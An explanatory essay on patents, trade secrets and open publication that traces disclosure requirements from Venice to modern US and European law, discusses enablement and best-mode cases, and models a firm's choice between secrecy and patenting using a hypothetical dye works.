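# Patents, trade secrets and the spread of technical knowledge, and whether the pattern holds for algorithms

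## Three things an inventor can do with a discovery

A patent is an exclusive right over an invention that a government grants for a limited time in return for a public description. A trade secret is valuable information that its holder keeps confidential and that the law protects against theft and breach of confidence. An inventor can also publish a discovery openly, in a journal or on a website, which requires no legal process and lets anyone use it. The choice among the three determines who learns a method and, separately, who may use it.

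Suppose a chemist at a dye works finds a cheaper way to make a familiar blue dye. The old process wastes half the raw material. Adding a pinch of a certain metal salt and keeping the vat within a narrow temperature range prevents most of that waste. The dye is the same blue as before, so a rival who buys a jar sees no sign of the change.

### Patenting the process

Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, a patent on a process gives the firm the right to exclude others from using that process in the United States, and from selling or importing goods made with it. Without the right to block imports, a dye maker's competitor could run the process in a foreign factory and ship the dye in. The patent lasts until 20 years after the filing date if the owner keeps paying the fees. It applies even to a chemist who independently discovers the same salt and temperature.

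However, a patent generally applies only in the country or region whose office granted it, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. A dye maker in a country where the firm never filed can read the patent and start using the process there at once.

The document has two parts. The specification describes the invention, and the claims define what others may not do. The U.S. Code's *Specification* requires a description clear and complete enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. (In strict US usage the claims are the closing part of the specification, but the word commonly means the description alone.) The dye works' specification would name the salt, the quantity and the temperature. The main claim might cover any process for making this dye with this salt between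 60 and 70 degrees. A rival who reads the description, sees why the salt helps and finds a different one that works at 90 degrees has learned from the patent without infringing it, which patent lawyers call inventing around.

The process must also be new. Examiners compare it with the prior art, which in many countries means everything made public anywhere in the world before the filing date. The process must not have been obvious to a skilled dyer, and it must be something the country's law allows people to patent.

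The USPTO, the United States patent office, keeps a firm's application, including the recipe, confidential for 18 months and then publishes it. Many other offices do the same, while some publish only when they grant the patent. The USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* describes an exception for applicants who certify that they will not file for the same invention in countries that publish at 18 months. If publication comes before the grant, rivals can read the recipe before any patent exists. If they use it, the owner of the eventual patent can seek a reasonable royalty from those who knew of the published application, provided the patent's claims are substantially the same as the published ones.

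In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), an opinion that WIPO reproduces, the US Supreme Court gave the standard reason for granting patents. A patent encourages inventors to take on costly research, and in return they must disclose the invention. Under this disclosure bargain, the government gives up years of free competition (17 at the time) and receives an addition to the general store of knowledge, which the court assumed would stimulate further advances. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2012), a review of the economic literature, describes how the public is supposed to benefit: other firms can avoid repeating the research, may learn something useful for their own, and can copy the invention quickly once the patent expires.

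### Keeping it secret

The firm could instead tell nobody outside the company. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. For the dye works, this would mean confidentiality agreements, a locked recipe book, and perhaps salt in unmarked drums. Protection begins at once, without an application or examination, and has no fixed end.

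Trade secrecy also covers information that no patent office would accept. WIPO's *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* includes records of failure. A list of forty other salts that ruined the batch could save a rival months of work, and the firm may guard it as it does the recipe.

The firm does not get exclusivity. A rival may not bribe the foreman or induce him to break his promise of confidence, but it may lawfully arrive at the process in two ways. Reverse engineering means working out how a product was made by studying it; here, traces of metal in the jar might reveal the salt, though probably not the temperature. Independent discovery means reaching the same result without learning it from the first inventor. EU law also permits both, as set out in *Trade Secrets* from IPPT, an online collection of European intellectual property law.

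*Kewanee* illustrates the limits of trade secret protection. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. By 1966, after 17 years and more than a million dollars, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. It kept much of the process secret. Former employees then formed or joined Bicron, which started up in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970, eight months later. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio's trade secret law to be enforced against the former employees, who had signed confidentiality agreements. But the court described trade secret law as a sieve compared with the barrier of patent law. Harshaw would have had no case if Bicron had worked out the process through its own research or by studying a crystal it had bought.

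Another danger of secrecy is that somebody who invents the process independently can patent it, as WIPO's *Trade Secrets* points out, because a process nobody outside the firm knows does not count as prior art. The dye works could then infringe that patent by using its own process. The U.S. Code's *Defense to infringement based on prior commercial use* gives some protection to a firm in that position, but Hall and colleagues describe such rights as generally limited.

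The public does not learn how the process works, and there is no fixed date when it will. The secret may last for generations or a few weeks. Legal protection ends when the process becomes generally known in the trade, for instance because a competitor works it out and publishes it.

The dye works also has know-how, the practical knowledge that makes a method work and that written descriptions often leave out, such as how the froth looks just before a batch spoils. Hall and colleagues class this tacit knowledge as something that neither patents nor secrecy discloses. It spreads mainly through people, and the law lets employees take some of it to a new employer. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, excludes from trade secrets the personal skills that an employee develops at work, so the foreman may use his skill at judging froth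 at a rival firm but may not take the secret recipe there.

A firm can also patent some discoveries and keep others secret. If the chemist had found a new dye as well as a new way of making it, the firm could patent the dye and keep the best manufacturing practice to itself. Hall and colleagues report this combination in the chemical industry.

### Publishing it

Finally, the chemist could publish the recipe in a journal. Rivals may then use it immediately without paying. In many countries the firm also loses its chance to patent the recipe, because the article is now prior art. Some countries allow a grace period, usually 6 to 12 months, in which an inventor who has published can still apply.

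Publishing a process gives it away, but it also earns the chemist credit and prevents anyone, including the firm, from patenting it. A firm that mainly wants to keep using its own process may care more about preventing others from patenting it than about excluding competitors. Publishing for this reason is called defensive publication. Hall and colleagues add that it can hinder rivals' patent applications for related inventions, because each new item of prior art makes the next step look more obvious.

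Readers get the information without the 18-month wait, but not necessarily all of it. No patent examiner checks whether a skilled dyer could follow the article, and a firm can name the salt but stay vague about the temperature. Hall and colleagues note that a firm can restrict or disguise a defensive publication enough to keep the information secret in practice.

### Learning a method and being allowed to use it

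Diffusion is the spread of a method to people who did not know it. Use is practising the method, which may need somebody's permission. The dye process shows how much a method's diffusion can differ from its use.

| State of the dye process | Do rivals know the method? | May rivals practise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application, not yet published | No | Yes, if they find it themselves, until a patent issues |
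| Application published, patent not yet granted | Yes | Yes, but in the US they may owe a royalty later |
| Patent in force | Yes | Only with the owner's permission, where the patent applies |
| Patent expired | Yes | Yes |
| Trade secret | No | Yes, if they find it by lawful means |
| Open publication | Yes | Yes, unless someone else's patent already covers it |

While a patent is in force, rivals know the method but may not use it. A trade secret leaves them free to use the method if they can discover it. The public therefore bears 20 years of restricted competition in blue dye under a patent, whereas under a trade secret it does not learn the method and bears the wages of every other chemist who repeats the search.

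Secrecy still lets some knowledge spread. The dye works can license its recipe to a factory abroad under a promise of confidence, though the recipe then reaches only the people who sign. The *Kewanee* court thought that without legal backing for such promises, firms would hoard their methods or build duplicate plants instead of sharing.

### The argument in three premises

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a result from given inputs. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the rule a computer uses to adjust an AI model during training. The dye works might have an algorithm that calculates the right vat temperature from measurements of each delivery of raw material.

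The distinction between diffusion and use underlies an argument about whether the lessons of industrial patents carry over to discoveries of this kind. It has three premises:

1. Patents bring out industrial know-how that would otherwise stay secret.
2. Patents do not do this for algorithms.
3. Cheap research changes the incentive to publish and makes secrecy less harmful.

Someone who accepts all three would expect the disclosure bargain to do little for algorithms and would worry less about its absence where research is cheap.

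The first premise is a claim about what would have happened without patents. If rivals could have worked out the invention from the product, the patent revealed nothing that would have stayed secret. And if a firm can keep its process secret, it may choose not to patent it. The majority in *Kewanee* called the chance that an inventor would pass up a patent he expected to get "remote indeed". Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome but doubted this claim. He wrote that secrecy with no time limit is plainly better than a time-limited patent for an inventor who means to use the invention himself, and he suspected that Harshaw's crystals were an example. The word "know-how" is also ambiguous. In its broad sense it includes the salt and the temperature, which a patent specification can state. In its narrow sense it means the look of the froth, which could remain known only to the foreman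 even after the patent is published.

An inventor may not be able to patent an algorithm. WIPO lists mathematical methods and computer programs among the things that many countries generally do not allow people to patent, although others do patent software. Unlike the dye works, a software firm can have both protection and concealment, by selling its program in machine-readable form under copyright and keeping the human-readable source code as a trade secret. However, AI companies have also published algorithms without patenting them.

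The third premise also comes from *Kewanee*. The majority relied on a theory from the sociology of science that discoveries come when the time is ripe, so if one person had not made a discovery, somebody else probably would have, and fairly soon. On that view, a secret harms society only by delaying access until the next inventor arrives and by adding the expense of a second search. Suppose the dye works spent ten years finding its salt. If a competitor can now repeat the search in a week, both the delay and the expense shrink. The effect on the incentive to publish is less clear. The firm gives up little by publishing a secret that would last only a week. But a competitor who can repeat the search in a week may also be able to build on the published recipe in a week, which is a reason to keep it secret.

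## What a patent must reveal

Patents can disclose know-how only to the extent that the law makes inventors write it down. Governments granted patents long before they asked for any description of the invention, and a US patent can still be valid if it omits much of what a factory would need to make the invention.

### How a description became the price of a patent

In 1421 the architect Filippo Brunelleschi asked Florence for an exclusive right to a cargo boat he had invented. Kostylo recounts in *Commentary on the Venetian Statute of 1474* (2008) that he was withholding the boat from the public for fear that someone else would take the profit, but offered to "disclose it to all" in return for "some prerogative". Florence granted him the right for three years and threatened to burn any rival's new craft. This is recognisably a disclosure bargain, although Brunelleschi offered to reveal the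 boat, not to write instructions for building one.

On 19 March 1474 the Venetian Senate turned such favours into a general rule. An inventor who registered a new, workable and useful device with a state office could stop others from copying it for ten years. A copyist had to pay 100 ducats and lost the device, according to the translation in History Walks Venice's *Venetian Patent law*. Kostylo thinks the statute mostly codified existing custom. The statute did not require a description from which a stranger could build the device. Venice wanted skilled people to come and work in the city, and it tried to stop those it already had from leaving. A glassworker who took the craft elsewhere faced banishment from the guild.

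English kings also used grants to attract trades. Hulme's *Patent History Materials Index* lists one from 1336 to two weavers from Brabant who would settle in York, and another from 1368 to three clockmakers from Delft. The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 limited patents to the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture, but it did not require a description either.

Written specifications became usual in England during the eighteenth century. At first neither patentees nor officials took much care over them, and the courts grew stricter only towards the end of the century. In *Liardet And Adams v Johnson And Another*, a dispute over stucco tried in 1778 (one law report gives the date as 1780), Lord Mansfield said the inventor must describe the invention so as to "teach an artist, when your term is out, to make it". By an artist he meant a craftsman. A few years later, in a case about Richard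 Arkwright's cotton machinery, Justice Buller wanted the specification to let the public use the secret as fully and profitably as the patentee did.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023) traces the disclosure requirement from the country's first patent statute, the Patent Act of 1790. The Act offered up to 14 years of exclusivity and required a specification that would let a skilled workman make the invention. In 1813 Justice Story wrote that a description too obscure to follow defrauds the public of what it should receive in return for that exclusivity.

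For both Mansfield and the 1790 Act, the public was to benefit after the patent expired, when anyone could use the invention. Neither mentioned rivals learning from the description before then, which is a large part of what economists now hope disclosure will achieve.

### Enablement

Section 112 of the US patent statute now requires enablement, a written description and the best mode. Enablement means that a skilled person can make and use the invention from the specification without undue experimentation. Some experimentation is acceptable, such as the few trial batches a dyer might run to allow for the local water.

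The more an inventor claims, the more the specification must teach, and *Amgen* shows what happens when it teaches too little. The drug company Amgen had developed an antibody that lowers cholesterol by attaching to PCSK9, a protein that otherwise destroys the receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood. The patent on that antibody gave its exact amino acid sequence and was not in dispute. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents, which claimed every antibody that attaches to certain parts of PCSK9 and blocks it.

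The specification gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies. Amgen's competitor Sanofi argued that the claims covered potentially millions more. Amgen offered two procedures for making the others. A scientist could generate a range of antibodies and test which ones worked, or take a known antibody, swap some amino acids for similar ones and test the result. The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid because both procedures left the reader to repeat Amgen's trial and error. It compared the claims with Samuel Morse's attempt to claim every use of electromagnetism for printing characters at a distance, when he had described only his own telegraph. In a passage that the law firm Taft quotes, the court said that an inventor who "claims a lot, but enables only a little" deprives the public of its side of the bargain.

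Examiners decide whether the experimentation is reasonable by weighing eight factors from an earlier case, *In re Wands* (1988). USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) keeps these factors after *Amgen* and applies them to every technology. For the dye works' metal-salt process, they would raise questions like these:

| *Wands* factor | Question about the dye process |
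|---|---|
| Breadth of the claims | Does the firm claim one salt or every metal salt? |
| Nature of the invention | Is it a chemical process or, say, a mechanical stirrer? |
| State of the prior art | Have dyers already put metal salts in their vats? |
| Level of ordinary skill | What does a competent dye chemist already know? |
| Predictability | If one salt works, will similar ones? |
| Direction from the inventor | Does the specification give quantities and temperatures? |
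| Working examples | Does it describe batches that succeeded? |
| Quantity of experimentation | Would the chemist need three trial batches or three thousand? |

A claim to using this salt between 60 and 70 degrees would probably pass, but a claim to using any metal salt that halves the waste would probably fail, particularly if the firm had tried forty others and each had ruined a batch.

Numerical ranges can cause the same trouble. The USPTO describes *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023), which concerned a botulinum toxin treatment. The claim covered response rates of 50% or more, which the court read as 50% to 100%. The patent office's appeal board found that a skilled reader could not achieve a rate above 62% without undue experimentation, and the court agreed that the claim was not enabled.

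Enablement lets a specification leave out whatever skilled people already know, so a patent can satisfy the law and still be useless to a beginner. The inventor also does not have to understand why the invention works. *Patenting the Unexplained* (Seymore, 2019) criticises this rule because a reader who wants the underlying science must look elsewhere. The dye works could patent its process without knowing why the salt prevents waste, and the patent would then give little help to a rival looking for a better salt.

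### Written description and best mode

Under the written description requirement, the specification must show a skilled reader that the inventor possessed what the patent claims by the filing date. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, confirmed in *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010) that this requirement is separate from enablement. Suppose the dye works described only a tin salt and, while its application was pending, amended its claims to cover a zinc salt that a rival had started using. A chemist might easily have made the zinc version from the tin recipe, which would satisfy enablement. But nothing in the original document would show that the firm had thought of zinc.

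A patent application must disclose the best mode, which is the way of carrying out the invention that the inventor considers best when filing. USPTO's *The Best Mode Requirement* (2017), a chapter of the examiners' manual, explains that this rule prevents inventors from disclosing their second-best version and keeping the best for themselves. Compliance therefore depends on what the inventor believed, unlike enablement, which depends on what a skilled reader could do. The inventor can omit routine details, which in one case included a computer program, because a programmer of ordinary skill could have written a workable one.

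Until 2011, a court could hold patent claims invalid if the inventor hid the best way they knew to carry out the invention, known as the "best mode". In some circumstances it could refuse to enforce the whole patent, as Vacca notes in *Patent Reform and Best Mode*. Critics argued that the rule ignored commercial reality and was unfair to foreign applicants, who did not face it at home. The America Invents Act of September 2011 kept the duty to disclose the best mode, but courts can no longer cancel a claim, or hold it invalid or unenforceable, because the inventor concealed it.

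Examiners can still reject an application for this reason, but the USPTO tells them to assume compliance unless they have evidence against it, and says that a proper rejection would be "extremely rare". Examiners ordinarily have no way to learn what an inventor held back. Such omissions usually came out in litigation, but they no longer affect whether the patent stands. Petherbridge and Rantanen, in *In Memoriam Best Mode*, conclude that Congress had effectively abolished the requirement.

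They also point out that a firm that hides its best version can sometimes patent it later as an improvement. The dye works might patent the range from 60 to 70 degrees, then seek a second patent on a narrow band around 64 degrees that gives an unusually pure blue. The second patent would be much harder to get if the first specification had mentioned 64 degrees.

### A valid laser patent without the recipe

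The Federal Circuit's *Spectra-Physics, Inc. v. Coherent, Inc.* (1987) shows how much know-how an enabling specification can omit. Coherent held two patents on a gas laser. The electrical discharge inside such a laser reaches 6,000 °C, and in Coherent's design copper cups carried the heat to the wall of a thin ceramic tube. The cups had to stay bonded to the tube through repeated heating and cooling, even though copper and ceramic expand at different rates.

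Coherent made the bond by brazing, or joining parts with a metal that melts at a lower temperature than they do. Its patents named the preferred material, an alloy of titanium, copper and silver called TiCuSil. The standard product sheet listed brazing conditions of 850 °C in a vacuum or dry argon, but these instructions were not enough to make a reliable joint. If the parts heated too quickly, they released trapped gases faster than the pump could remove them, and any oxygen among those gases could weaken the joint.

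Coherent's Wayne Mefferd worked out a six-stage heating cycle. He heated the assembly to 750 °C over an hour and a half to two hours, in a near-vacuum of a ten-thousandth of a torr. He held it there for 10 to 15 minutes while lowering the pressure further, then took about 15 minutes to reach 850 °C. After holding that temperature for a set time, he let the oven cool to 750 °C, added argon and switched it off. Neither patent contained any of this. Researchers at Spectra-Physics had tried for two and a half years to make a dependable TiCuSil joint and failed.

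The court nevertheless found both patents enabling, because they also mentioned brazing with molybdenum and manganese, a method already common in the industry, and one workable method was enough. Spectra-Physics objected that its own version of that method had taken nearly a year to develop. The court replied that it had taken only three months to develop a workable technique once a design was chosen, and that much of the company's effort had gone into making a commercially successful product. A specification can therefore be enabling even if it omits much of what a factory needs to make such a product.

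Coherent lost on best mode instead. It argued that its cycle suited only its own ovens, so the settings would be useless to anyone else. The argument has some merit, since much factory know-how is specific to particular equipment. But Coherent had given no details of the cycle at all, and the Federal Circuit treated the omission as concealment and held both patents invalid. Since the 2011 reform, a court that reached the same findings would have to leave the patents in force.

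Even a scrupulous applicant reveals less than a manufacturer knows. The USPTO manual states that a specification need not be a "production specification", and an inventor who files abroad first need not add a better method discovered between that filing and the US one. Manufacturers also learn much of what they know about a process after filing the application. The dye works could honestly describe its best laboratory batch and have no duty to disclose what it learned from running the vats over the next ten years.

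### Sufficiency in Europe

Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, the treaty that governs applications to the European Patent Office, requires an applicant to disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. This requirement, called sufficiency, is much the same as US enablement. The treaty's regulations also require the applicant to describe in detail at least one way of carrying out the invention, which need not be the best way. US practice has therefore been closer to Europe's since 2011.

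European courts also invalidate claims that go beyond what the description supports. In *Warner-Lambert v Generics* (2018), which cites *Liardet*, the UK Supreme Court considered a patent that claimed the use of a drug to treat neuropathic pain, which is caused by nerve damage. A majority of the judges found that the specification made success plausible only for inflammatory pain, so the court held the claim to neuropathic pain invalid for insufficiency.

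### Publication after 18 months

For most of US history, the public saw a specification only when the patent was granted. An applicant who failed or gave up could still keep the invention secret. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 introduced publication after 18 months for applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 (USPTO, *Pending Applications*, 2015). The period runs from the earliest filing date the applicant relies on. If the dye works files in Germany and relies on that date when it files in the United States a year later, the US office will publish its application about six months after receiving it.

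*35 USC 122* exempts some applications from publication at 18 months. These include applications under a government secrecy order and those no longer pending, so a firm that withdraws early enough keeps its invention secret. Inventions filed only in the United States are also exempt, but only if the applicant requests this on the day of filing. If the applicant later files in a country that publishes at 18 months, it must tell the USPTO within 45 days, or the USPTO treats the US application as abandoned.

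Under the 18-month rule, most applicants now disclose the description before they know whether they will get a patent, and they cannot make it secret again if the examiner refuses. Rivals also see it far earlier than Mansfield's craftsman needed to. Economists have used the 1999 reform to measure how this earlier disclosure affects later research.

### Would the public have learned it anyway?

Even if every specification were complete, the public might gain little, because inventors choose which inventions to patent. Critics were already making this argument in the nineteenth-century campaigns against patents, whose history Machlup and Penrose (1950) wrote in *The Patent Controversy in the Nineteenth Century*. Roin (2005), in *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)*, put a similar doubt in the title. The argument runs roughly as follows:

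1. An inventor can tell whether an invention would stay secret for longer than a patent would last.
2. If it would, secrecy is worth more than a patent, so the inventor keeps it secret.
3. If it would not, the inventor patents it, but the public would have learned it anyway.

The conclusion is that patents reveal only what inventors could not have kept secret. Techdirt's *Can We Get Rid Of The Disclosure Myth For Patents?* (2007) adds that patents give inventors control for longer than secrecy would have.

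Coherent's lasers fit this account well. The company's patents described the arrangement of cups and discs, which a competitor could presumably have seen by opening a laser, but left out the brazing cycle, which would have been much harder to work out that way. Spectra-Physics restarted its project in 1981, after Coherent's laser went on sale. The patents did not issue until 1983, and under the rules of the time the public could not read them before then.

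Still, the premises are oversimplified. Inventors are not good at predicting how long a secret will last. In *Kewanee*, Bicron matched Harshaw's crystals within months of starting up, with the help of Harshaw's former employees. A firm that worries about such departures, or about a rival patenting the same process, may patent something that would otherwise have stayed hidden for decades, and so disclose a real secret to the public.

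Even when a secret would last, keeping it is probably not always worth more than patenting, since only a patent excludes independent discoverers. But the dye works would have trouble proving that a rival was using the process in its own factory, so a patent on a hidden process is worth less than it appears.

Even if the public would eventually have learned an invention anyway, a patent can reveal it sooner while delaying its free use. Suppose a secret process would have leaked to the whole trade after 12 years. If the inventor patents it instead and the application is published after 18 months, rivals learn the process ten and a half years sooner. But they may not use it freely until the patent expires after 20 years, eight years later than under secrecy. Whether the public benefits overall depends on how much rivals can do with the knowledge before then, for example by inventing around the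 patent.

These replies weaken the argument most for inventions whose secrecy is uncertain or short-lived. They weaken it much less for processes that a firm can confidently hide and use itself, which include a good deal of valuable industrial know-how.

Ouellette (2012) argues in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* that "we require disclosure because we grant patents", not the other way round. Writing for IPWatchdog (2013), she said that the patent system exists to encourage people to create inventions and bring them to market, and that disclosure does not justify the system's costs.

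Suppose the government grants the dye works a patent anyway, as a reward for its research. Rivals will be shut out of the process for the same number of years however clear the specification is, but a clear one at least gives them something to learn from. Even if the objection shows that disclosure is a poor reason for having patents, a government that grants them still has a reason to require good descriptions.

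Ouellette would require more disclosure. One of her proposals would oblige patent holders to answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers trying to reproduce an invention. She also disputes that patents contain nothing new, citing a survey of nanotechnology researchers. Seymore (2016), in *Symposium*, warns, however, that stricter rules may push some inventors into secrecy, leaving the public with no description at all. Ouellette thinks the benefits of better disclosure probably outweigh any loss of incentive to innovate.

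Her reply defends the disclosure requirement well, but it gives little support to the premise that patents bring out know-how that would otherwise stay secret. A stricter disclosure rule makes the dye works reveal more if it would have patented its process anyway, but gives it another reason to keep the process secret if it was already inclined to.

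## Trade secrets, and how inventors choose between secrecy and a patent

Patents disclose only what inventors choose to patent. An inventor considering secrecy has to guess how soon the secret would get out and how well a patent would hold up. Trade secret law affects the first guess because it prohibits some of the ways a rival could learn the invention.

### What trade secret law forbids and permits

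US trade secret law began as state court decisions. In 1979 a national body that drafts model state laws published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which it revised in 1985. By 2018 every state except New York and North Carolina had adopted it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also let owners sue under federal law if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

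Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, writes that an owner must prove that the information qualifies as a trade secret and that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if done by improper means, such as theft, bribery, deception, espionage or a breach of confidence. The federal act states that reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means. A person who learns a secret in either way may use, sell or publish it.

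The law also applies to people who never promised the owner anything. If the dye works' foreman sells the recipe to a broker, a rival who buys it knowing where it came from is liable too. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was still building and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. They had broken no other law, but a federal appeals court ruled against them because DuPont could have hidden the process only by putting an enormously expensive roof over the building site. Lemley doubts that looking at the same plant in online satellite pictures would be illegal today.

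A court can award damages and order the defendant to stop using the secret. Sometimes the order lasts only long enough to cancel the defendant's head start. If a rival would have needed two years to find the dye process honestly, the court might bar it from using the stolen recipe for two years. Some thefts of trade secrets are also crimes.

Trade secret protection has no fixed term, but it can end before anyone discovers the secret. Hrdy and Lemley (2021) argue in *Abandoning Trade Secrets* that a company can abandon a secret by no longer getting economic value from keeping it, for example when the information becomes obsolete. The company has no duty to publish an abandoned secret, so the public may still never see it.

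### Can a law about secrets increase sharing?

Lemley argues that trade secret law leads firms to share more than they otherwise would. His first reason is that legal protection replaces physical protection. DuPont, for example, did not have to build a roof over its unfinished plant to protect its process from aerial photography. Without the law, he thinks, firms would spend too much on walls and guards and would tell fewer employees and contractors how their processes work.

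He cites a 1990 study by Robert Sherwood of businesses in Mexico and Brazil, where firms could not rely on the courts to protect their secrets. Some avoided giving work to outside contractors who could have done it more efficiently, and some hired relatives instead of better-qualified strangers. This fits the argument, but Sherwood's firms had several reasons to distrust the courts, so the study cannot separate the effect of trade secret law from that of a weak legal system.

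Lemley's second reason is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose the dye works offers to sell its process to a larger company. The buyer cannot tell what the process is worth until it hears the details, but once it has heard them it has no need to pay. A legal duty of confidence lets the dye works explain the process first and negotiate afterwards.

The legal scholar Robert Bone objects that ordinary contract law could provide most of this protection. Lemley replies that many buyers will not sign a confidentiality agreement before they know what it covers, and that venture capitalists are notorious for refusing. Courts can infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances even without a signed agreement. That helps in some negotiations, but the duty would be hard to infer for an investor who has openly refused to promise confidentiality.

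Even if Lemley is right, firms share their secrets only with people who must keep them from everyone else. Trade secret law could therefore increase sharing among business partners while reducing what the public learns, if it leads some firms to choose secrecy over patents.

Lemley considers whether trade secret law draws inventors away from patents for three kinds of invention. Anyone who sees a paper clip knows how it works, so its inventor will seek a patent or go without protection. The formula for Coca-Cola is hard to discover from the drink, so its owner would keep it secret with or without legal help, and the law only makes the secrecy less extreme. Software source code falls in between, because a determined rival might reconstruct it from the program on sale. Lemley concedes that the effect is ambiguous in this case, because trade secret law might lead firms to choose secrecy when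 they would otherwise have patented.

He thinks trade secret protection is too weak for much of this to happen, because others are free to reverse engineer or rediscover the secret. He also believes that patents teach readers little, in which case the public would not lose much anyway. Economists have since been able to test the first claim, because the states adopted the Uniform Act in different years.

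### How fast industrial secrets leaked

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned what the firms were doing. He found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and that details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

If those details leak a year after a firm files for a patent, rivals learn them six months before the patent office publishes the application. Publication then reveals little to the rivals who matter most, though it may still inform people outside the industry.

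These are averages, however, and a rival that learns a secret may still be unable to copy the invention. Spectra-Physics knew which alloy to use for its laser joints but could not make a dependable joint for two and a half years. The averages may also hide a few processes that stayed secret for decades, which are the ones for which the disclosure bargain matters most.

### A simple model of the choice

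The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real industry. Suppose the dye works' process earns an extra profit of π a year as long as no rival can use it. The firm values later profits less than earlier ones, at a discount rate of r a year.

The loss rate, λ, is the yearly rate at which a secret stops being exclusive through a leak, reverse engineering or independent discovery. If λ is constant, the chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−λt), and its average life is 1/λ years. Multiplying each year's discounted profit by the chance that the firm still has the secret, and adding up the results for all future years, gives:

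Value of the secret = π/(r + λ)

The risk of losing the secret thus acts like an addition to the discount rate.

A patent lasts T years and holds up with probability θ. "Holding up" means more than surviving a challenge in court. The firm must also be able to detect copying and stop it, and rivals must not be able to invent around the claims. The model assumes that a patent that fails is worth nothing, since everyone has read the recipe. This gives:

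Value of the patent = θπ(1 − e^(−rT))/r

Secrecy is worth more than a patent when λ is below r/[θ(1 − e^(−rT))] − r. The profit π cancels out, so its size does not affect the choice. The table uses a discount rate of 10% (r = 0.1) and a patent term of 20 years (T = 20).

| Chance that the patent holds up (θ) | Value of the patent, in years of profit | Secrecy wins if λ is below | Average life of a secret at that λ |
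|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 0.016 | 64 years |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.13 | 7.6 years |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 years |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 11 months |

If the patent is certain to hold up, almost any inventor should take it. A secret that never leaked would be worth 10 years of profit, only about 16% more than the patent, because profits more than 20 years away are worth little today. A secret that might leak would have to last 64 years on average to be worth as much as the patent.

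If the patent has an even chance of holding up, the firm should prefer a secret it expects to last eight years, although the patent would run for 20. If the chance is one in ten, even a secret with an expected life of one year is slightly better than a patent. The table includes a probability of 0.25 because Lemley cites a study in which patent owners won about a quarter of infringement suits. Disputes that reach judgment are unlikely to be typical, though, so that figure may be too low for an ordinary patent.

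The old argument that patents reveal only what would have come out anyway assumed that inventors choose by comparing how long a secret and a patent would last. In the model, the strength of the patent also matters. An inventor can prefer a strong patent to a secret that would have lasted 50 years, and may reject a weak patent even if the secret would last only two.

On the model's assumptions, the premise that patents bring out hidden know-how is also much more plausible for strong patents than for weak ones. When patents are weak (θ = 0.1), the firm patents only inventions it could expect to keep secret for less than 11 months. At least four out of five of those secrets would have been lost within 18 months, before the patent office published anything. When patents are stronger (θ = 0.5), the longest-lasting secrets that the firm chooses to patent would have had about an 82% chance of surviving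 18 months.

If a secret lasts one year on average, which is roughly how long Mansfield found details take to leak, λ is 1. The secret is then worth about 0.9 years of profit, so a patent is better if its chance of holding up is above about 11%. But if rivals need another four years to turn what they have heard into a working process, the firm keeps its advantage for about five years and the effective λ is closer to 0.2.

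The dye works' process differs from a new dye in both λ and θ. Rivals cannot learn the process by examining the dye, so λ is low. The firm cannot see what rivals do in their own factories, so a patent is hard to enforce and θ is low too. Both facts favour secrecy. With a new dye, rivals can analyse a sample, which raises λ, and the firm can analyse rivals' dyes to detect copying, which raises θ. Both favour a patent. Cheaper research also raises λ, because it makes independent discovery quicker.

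The model leaves out several things that firms care about. Filing costs money, which matters more for small inventions. A published patent may help rivals with their own research even though it bars them from using the invention. Many firms also patent part of an invention and keep the rest secret.

### Three published models

Rivals can learn from a firm's decision to file as well as from the patent itself. In *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985) modelled an inventor who knows more than its competitor about how profitable imitation would be, and whose patent does not cover every possible imitation. If the dye works patented all its valuable processes and none of its poor ones, rivals would learn from each filing where to look for a profitable variant. In the model, the inventor therefore patents only some of its inventions. This gives firms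 a reason for secrecy that π/(r + λ) leaves out, and it would apply even if filing were free.

In *Little Patents and Big Secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) model an inventor who has found a way to cut production costs and must choose how much of it to disclose. Only the inventor knows how large the savings are. Disclosing more can convince a competitor that it faces a low-cost rival, but it also gives the competitor more to copy. When patents offer limited protection, the inventor patents and fully discloses small improvements, patents medium ones but discloses them only partly, and relies mainly on secrecy for large ones.

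This differs from the simple model, in which the size of the invention makes no difference. It also weakens the case for the disclosure bargain, because the public would see many minor improvements and few major ones. A count of published patents could then greatly overstate how much important know-how inventors had disclosed. But the result depends on patents being weak, so it fits the dye works with its hidden vats better than a drug company with a well-protected molecule.

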